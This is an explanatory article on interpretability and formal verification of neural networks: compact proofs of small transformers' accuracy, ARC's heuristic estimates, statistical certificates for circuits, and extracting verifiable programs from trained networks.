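Transformer programs, introduced by Friedman, Wettig and Chen in 2023, apply a similar idea to the networks used for language. They are transformers restricted to storing information in separate variables, each with a limited set of values. Each attention head selects one token according to a fixed rule. To reverse a five-item list, for instance, a head at the second position would select the fourth item. After training, a script can convert the whole network into an ordinary computer program.

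Training makes small adjustments, but a choice of one token cannot change by a small amount, so the method starts with soft choices and gradually makes them definite. On small tasks such as sorting short lists, the resulting programs performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. This is good evidence that training can find readable algorithms for simple tasks, but not that it could do so for a large language model.

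### How much stays opaque?

When a system attaches logic to a neural network, most of the computation usually stays opaque. The digit-recognition network in DeepProbLog has about 44,000 parameters, judging by its listed layers, while the addition rule takes one line. A user can check that 3 + 5 = 8 but can't see why the network read an image as a 3. The user can still correct a misread digit by looking at the image, but correction is harder when the concept is a matter of judgement, such as whether the road ahead is clear.

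A formula or program found by search can be completely open to inspection, even if a black box produced it, but its length limits how much of it a person can read. A person can easily read CLIPPER's ten or so rules, but not a formula with 50,000 nodes. Converted KANs and transformer programs are also open to inspection, but converting a KAN can add error if the chosen formulas do not match its curves exactly.

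Symbolic structure is most likely to improve accuracy when training data are scarce and people know a correct rule, as in arithmetic. When numerical data follow a short law, a formula may lose no accuracy and may also predict better outside the training range, if the search finds the right law. Lenders have neither advantage, since no known equation determines who will repay. For them, a set of rules or a formula is one more interpretable tabular model, and they still have to balance its length against its error.

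## Can mathematical proof turn an explanation into a guarantee?

If researchers know how a very small network reaches its answers, they can sometimes prove that it is right on most possible inputs without running it on all of them. In larger networks, the parts of the computation that nobody can explain have so far made such proofs too weak to be useful, so some researchers aim for accurate estimates or statistical guarantees instead.

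### A proof about one trained model

Learning-theory bounds cover every model in a class. The proofs in this section concern one trained model *M* with fixed weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the general form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

Here *t* is a random input, *l* is its correct answer, and *f* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The left side is the model's accuracy over a chosen distribution of inputs, and *b* is the lower bound that the proof establishes. A test on a random sample can overestimate accuracy by chance. The proven bound is certain, but only for the chosen distribution.

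The proof consists of a program that reads the model's weights and computes *b*, and a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound low, but the bound still holds.

One valid program always returns a lower bound of zero, which is true of every model but useless. Another runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy. This needs no understanding of the model but soon becomes impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of 20 tokens. A good explanation should let the program check far fewer cases and still return a high bound. Gross and colleagues call such proofs compact, and measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

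### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no other layers and, judging by its listed dimensions, about 8,300 weights. The 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible input sequences are few enough to check individually.

The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 37, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times the weight of the 37 and roughly 98 percent of the total, so the model outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

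This explanation shortens the proof in two stages. The first relies on the head's output being a weighted average of each number's contribution. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right on a mixed sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For 12, 40, 7, 37, the simpler sequences keep 40 as the largest number and 37 in last place, but contain at most one other number, as in 12, 40, 12, 37 or 7, 40, 7, 37. The program also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking each one. As a result, the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

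The head gives almost no weight to numbers far below the largest, so in the second stage the program assumes the worst case for these small numbers instead of checking each one. With similar shortcuts elsewhere, the amount of computation grows more slowly than the cube.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (every sequence) | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
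| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |

These are averages over the 151 models. True accuracy is 99.92 percent in every row, and only the share the proof can certify falls. The sub-cubic proof fails to certify about 30 percent of sequences, although the models get nearly all of them right. In a replacement model, by contrast, the predictions get worse.

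How the program combines worst cases greatly affects the guarantee. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The first term is 3 for number A and 1 for number B, and the second is 1 for A and 3 for B. The sum is always 4, but adding the two separate minimums gives 2, as if the number could be A and B at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certifies only 34.9 percent.

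The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits each model. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher. For proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be higher for models that followed this pattern more closely.

### Why small unexplained errors ruin a bound

A proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts of a model could do. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the lead by 0.1. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 point, so the right answer nearly always wins. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for all 100 lowering the lead. Together they would lower it by 10 points, so the proof can't guarantee that the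 right answer wins.

Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their one-layer models. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing the product with one simple pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

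Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the basic inequality for a network with many layers:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

Here *ε<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the bound on the error after layer *ℓ*, *δ<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the new error from that layer, and *K<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds 0.01 and can magnify earlier errors fivefold, the bound grows from 0.01 to 0.06, 0.31 and 1.56 over four layers. The actual error may stay near 0.01 throughout, because few inputs trigger the largest magnification.

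### Other tasks and larger models

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible pairs. The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
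2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Symmetry makes this lead the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It certifies every pair for which the lead is larger than this difference.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It certified at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half did not work as the explanation described.

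An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero every time. Its proponents had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network they knew it could not explain. Proofs can therefore expose gaps that such experiments miss. But a bound of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be partly right or the proof too pessimistic. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs a promising one, although Jaburi also worked on the proofs for these networks.

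Neither of these tasks involved a transformer's MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one with 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

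Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, *c* is a possible answer, *k* is a frequency the network learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each neuron has its own angle *φ* and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The right side is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

A program can bound the error using only the position and width of each rectangle, without running the MLP on every pair of numbers. The bound was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's typical size, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. A bound below 100 percent counts as non-trivial, but this one applies to the error in the MLP's output and does not guarantee how often the model answers correctly.

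People had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave a non-trivial bound for a single MLP layer but only a trivial one for the whole model.

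One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of the total feature input to a neuron. A training penalty raised that share to 60 percent, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the model's activations almost as well. This should make later proofs tighter, though not yet tight enough for the whole model.

Other projects get further by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports checking a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks on 1,280 prompts, in a model the size of GPT-2. To make the check possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with programs, so the result does not apply to the original model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention,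 such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs within a limited distance of a given one.

In all this work, the largest complete models with a non-trivial compact bound on accuracy have only one layer of attention or neurons. Researchers have not yet proved such a bound for a whole language model, even a small one.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the largest-number task, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proving the absence of a pattern is often out of reach. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is a sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern.

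ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which treat the unexplained parts of a network as unrelated until someone identifies a connection. In the example with 100 small effects, the estimate would be a lead of 3, give or take about 1, instead of a worst case of −7. ARC's estimates for the largest-number models were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a proven bound, however, an estimate can overstate accuracy if someone overlooks a pattern.

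ARC judges how much an explanation accounts for by adding the "surprise" it leaves to the surprise in the explanation itself, both measured in bits. For example, a logic circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs has 256 bits of surprise with no explanation. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other explains the behaviour completely, leaving only the 23 bits in the explanation itself.

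In 2025, ARC adopted the more specific goal of beating random sampling, which estimates a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs (ARC, *Competing with sampling*). ARC's researchers conjecture that, given suitable information about a network's structure, some method of reasoning from that structure can always produce an estimate at least as accurate with the same compute.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. For a single neuron, if the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A formula gives this immediately, while an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For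 whole networks, the method tracks averages, correlations and more complicated departures from a normal distribution.

With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could measure, with a typical error below 30 percent. Rare events matter for safety because a model proven right 95 percent of the time could still make a disastrous mistake in one case in a million.

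Trained networks are much harder, because training gives their weights structure that the method does not account for. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models released in January 2026, includes a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers consider a model with 32 parameters more or less fully understood. In a model with 432 parameters, they identified what several neurons compute, but they could not use this to produce an estimate of the model's accuracy that was competitive with sampling. They would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

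ARC's approach could produce trustworthy predictions about a network without making the network understandable to people. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would read it instead of a person.

### Statistical certificates

A third option is to test an explanation by experiment and limit the chance of accepting a false one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The price of knowing how a network computes* for claims such as "these two attention heads carry the answer". In each trial, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. The claim counts as true if the model switches more than, say, 90 percent of the time.

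They prove that a test with at most a probability *α* of accepting a false claim needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average to confirm a true one. *D*\* measures how much information each trial gives for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. In the simplest case, with *α* at 5 percent and a threshold of 90 percent, a true success rate of 95 percent requires at least about 180 trials. A rate of 91 percent requires about 5,200. Simple estimates from 100 prompts are therefore risky, and in their tests such estimates accepted false claims near the threshold 38 percent of the time.

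He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, far larger than any network with a compact proof of its accuracy. The certificates scale better than such proofs because they need not cover every possible input or the rest of the network. But each certificate covers only one claim about one task, for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment, and the same attention heads might not carry the answer on a prompt too unusual to have appeared in that experiment.

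## Does combining the approaches make an accurate model transparent?

Researchers have turned some small networks into short programs that give the same answers, and have proved at least one of those programs correct. For such networks, combining methods can give full transparency with no loss of accuracy. On tabular data, a system that joins a neural network to learned rules was less accurate than boosted trees, and its rules only partly described the network. Nobody has yet made a large language model transparent by combining methods. Each method works on the results of the one before it, so any mistakes carry over.

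### The case for combining them

Mechanistic methods can find the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, but they often describe them loosely. Symbolic methods state rules exactly, and mathematical methods can check an exact statement for every input. A combined method would find the parts, write a program that describes what they do, and prove that the program is correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) links the first two steps by connecting research on circuits and sparse features with neuro-symbolic systems that produce executable rules.

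Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case, arguing that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning algorithms rather than running them. Training can improve every weight a little at a time, while a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. Ordinary software could then run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. They propose that AI tools extract the algorithm from the network as code and prove that the code meets a specification written by people. Developers would then deploy the code instead of the network. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, and they cite a proof checker only 300 lines long.

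*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes the same kind of extraction in a broader plan. The plan also needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. The paper ranks ways of verifying a system from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. A level 9 proof can be just as certain even if nobody can follow it, so a proof can guarantee something about a system without making the system transparent.

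Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance if the software replicates what the network does. A program that lists all the network's multiplications would easily meet that condition, but it would explain nothing. It is harder to know whether a much shorter program would give the same answers, and whether a machine could find it.

### Programs extracted from small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that extracts programs automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state at each step. MIPS has four stages:

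1. It looks for the smallest network that gets every test case right.
2. It simplifies the weights, for example by rounding any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for clusters among the hidden states and labels them with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for formulas that connect the labels, and writes them as a Python program.

For example, suppose a hidden state only takes values such as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5) multiplied by 1.5, plus 0.2. The program can store the whole numbers instead.

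In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The extracted program takes two input digits and the previous carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three digits are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program works from right to left, writing 0 and carrying 1 twice, then writing 1. The result is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that this method correctly adds any two binary numbers, although the proof took manual work.

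MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already discarded tasks that the networks could not learn, so the 30 failures came from the extraction. They identify two main causes:

- **Noise and nonlinearity.** The hidden states were sometimes too imprecise to label correctly. A few wrong entries in the resulting table were enough to stop the search from finding a formula, even when a person could have recognised it.
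- **Continuous computation.** Some networks stored information as a continuous quantity instead of in separate clusters, for example when tracking which digit had occurred most often.

Small changes to a task could determine whether a program can be extracted from a model. MIPS extracted one for adding numbers in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest having a language model write the code directly. In early 2024, Michaud and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30 of the tasks from example inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but newer language models would probably do better.

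Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, make it easier to extract code from a network by restricting the network in advance. By the end of training, each attention head in their transformer copies one number from one position, and each small block of neurons normally combines only two numbers. Statistical tests then identify what each head copies, and symbolic regression finds a formula for each block. For the parity of two bits, the extracted code simplifies to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1.

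Zhang and colleagues' programs got every test case right on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS could not handle. But on a task about motion in a magnetic field, only 2 percent of the answers were right. The researchers say their design deliberately gives up some expressivity for interpretability. A calculation that uses the whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

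Ordinary transformers can also contain short programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small models into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The translation is exact if linear steps can replace the model's normalisation steps without changing its output, but the program can be enormous. For a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a string, the full program would have 16,201,616 lines. After the researchers removed the parts that barely affected the answers, three lines remained, which count how often each character occurs and output the most common one. A one-layer model's program shrank from 56 lines to three.

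Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested whether they also worked on inputs up to 150 tokens long. Decompiling succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model passed this test, and on nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where a model passed. It failed for the models that did not pass. This suggests that a network that has learned a general rule often has a short equivalent program, while one that relies on many special cases may have none. However, they counted a program as successful if it matched the model on at least 90 percent of inputs, so a successful program could still differ from the model on up to one input in ten.

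### Rules attached to a tabular network

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) combines a neural network, a sparse autoencoder and learned rules in a model for tabular data. The network turns each record into a list of numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites the list as a set of features. The prediction is a weighted sum of those features. For each feature, a separate program finds a short rule that describes the training records that activate it most strongly.

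The researchers compared the model, XNNTab, with others on seven datasets. The table shows macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the classes:

| Dataset | XNNTab | Plain network | XGBoost | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 |
| Customer churn | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 |
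| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

XNNTab performed about as well as the plain network, so adding the autoencoder did not noticeably reduce accuracy. XGBoost was ahead on six datasets, by 6.4 points on forest cover and by two points or less on the other five. The researchers included decision trees and logistic regression as interpretable models but did not test an explainable boosting machine, which typically comes much closer to the accuracy of boosted trees.

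The rules are short, with about two conditions each, but a prediction can depend on many of them. On average, 3.3 features were active per prediction for spam, 19 for credit and 115 for forest cover. Some rules also overlap heavily. On the income data, three features have rules for unmarried people with limited education, up to ages 37, 34 and 31. Each of these rules covers only 55 to 61 percent of the people who strongly activate its feature.

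Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc explanations and that some features have no rule. The model still uses those features to make predictions. The scores in the table are for the network, since the researchers did not test a model that predicts from the rules alone. A user can see exactly how much each feature contributes but has only a partial description of what it means.

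### How errors build up

Suppose a network's computation has 48 steps, one for each of the attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, and the interpretable version of each step is correct on 99 percent of inputs. If errors at different steps are independent, all 48 steps are correct on about 62 percent of inputs (0.99<sup>48</sup>).

Real errors need not behave this way. All the steps are correct on 99 percent of inputs if the same unusual inputs cause the errors at every step, but on only 52 percent if no input causes more than one error. An error at one step may also have no effect on the final answer, or later steps may magnify it. Researchers therefore have to run the whole replacement to find out how faithful it is, because they cannot work that out from the fidelity of its parts.

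A proof has to assume that every layer magnifies errors as much as it can, as in the inequality given earlier. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, used the proof checker Lean to verify a bound of this kind for a model whose blocks are replaced one by one. When Andric applied the method to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, the replacement's internal values differed from the original's by at most about 2.13 on ten test prompts. But for five of the blocks, the estimated limit on how much the block can magnify an error was between about 160,000 and 600,000. If every later block had a limit of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block would alone add more than 10<sup>108</sup> to the bound. Actual magnification seems to be much smaller. When Andric weakened part of one block, a change of 4.26 there grew only about tenfold by the end of the model.

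The replacement blocks were also no easier to read than the originals, because Andric copied the weights and changed only the code that runs them. The small errors therefore show that the copying worked, but not that a simpler description would be as faithful. Andric also tested the same kind of copy on three blocks of a model with 3 billion parameters.

### What a proof about the program says about the network

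Suppose someone proves that an extracted program is right on a share *a* of inputs, and the program agrees with the network on a share *m*. The program is wrong on at most 1 − *a* of inputs, and the two disagree on at most 1 − *m*. The network must therefore be right on at least

$$a + m - 1$$

of inputs. If the program is always right and agrees with the network on 90 percent of inputs, the network is right on at least 90 percent. However, a proof that the program never does something dangerous would not carry over to the network, because the network could do it on the other 10 percent. The share *m* is also usually an estimate from a sample, so it may not hold for unusual inputs.

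Deploying the program instead of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, avoids this problem because the proof then applies to the system in use. But accuracy falls if the network was right where the two disagree. Keeping the network preserves its accuracy but leaves only a weak guarantee. This choice is unnecessary for the binary adder, since the network and the program both gave the right answer on every test case.

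### Covering gaps or sharing them

A combination adds most when one method can detect errors that another would miss. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this by feeding the same input to a network and its circuit and using a verification program to limit how far their outputs can differ. The guarantee has the form

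$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen input}$$

where *f<sub>G</sub>* is the full network, *f<sub>C</sub>* is the circuit and *δ* is the largest difference allowed. This gives a proven bound on the gap between explanation and original. In tests on image models, circuits found by sampling alone could fail after even tiny changes to the input. The guarantee covers only the regions around the chosen inputs, and a verified circuit may still be hard for people to understand.

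Hadad and colleagues also show why testing one part at a time can make a circuit look more complicated than it is. Suppose a circuit has three parts. One outputs the correct bit, and the other two output the same irrelevant bit. The circuit's answer is 1 if an odd number of parts output 1, so the two irrelevant bits always cancel. Removing only one of them breaks the circuit, which makes both look necessary, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged. A stricter search that tests groups of parts can find the simpler circuit.

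The methods in other combinations share a limitation. In XNNTab, the autoencoder and the rules both come from the training records, so neither shows what a feature does on kinds of records missing from that data. A similar problem may affect language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly used easily recognised patterns in text to show that autoencoder features are interpretable. It is still unclear whether the features also capture higher-level behaviour, and turning them into rules based on the same patterns would not resolve this.

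Logic and proof can also miss the same error. If a car's network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, as in the reasoning shortcuts described earlier, a proof that the car obeys its traffic rules will not reveal the mistake, and neither will a second proof about the same rules. Checking the network's labels against real images would reveal it.

A proof also depends on its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally and that a system may exploit a poor substitute for it. They suggest that specifying the behaviour of a whole system can be easier than specifying each part. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a safe distance from other vehicles more easily than correct recognition of every object. Proving that the car keeps this distance also requires a world model that covers the network's possible recognition errors.

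### The answer for three kinds of model

Combining the approaches can make a small network trained on an algorithmic task completely transparent without reducing its accuracy, if the network has learned a short rule and the extraction finds it. The binary adder is the clearest case, with an accurate network, a readable program and a proof. But a programmer could write down the rules for many of these tasks directly. The method would be more useful for a task whose rule nobody knows, but people would then have to decide what counts as a correct program before they could prove anything about it.

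There is usually little reason to train an opaque network on tabular data and then extract rules from it. An explainable boosting machine can be almost as accurate as boosted trees, and it computes its predictions directly from the curves it displays, so the curves describe the model exactly. The more promising combinations also produce a single readable model. For example, a foundation model can choose which pairs of features a GAM should include, and a constraint can guarantee that a loan applicant's predicted risk never rises when a safety score improves.

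For large language models, the first step, finding interpretable parts, is still the weakest. Copies of language models that used only a few interpretable parts at a time performed only about as well as models trained with a tenth of the compute. Writing those parts as rules, or proving theorems about them, would not restore what the parts leave out. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

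Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. One of their extracted programs copies a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and outputting the token that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads that do the same in real language models. Extracting and checking such a program could explain how a model repeats a name from earlier in a document, but not how the rest of the model affects whether it does so.
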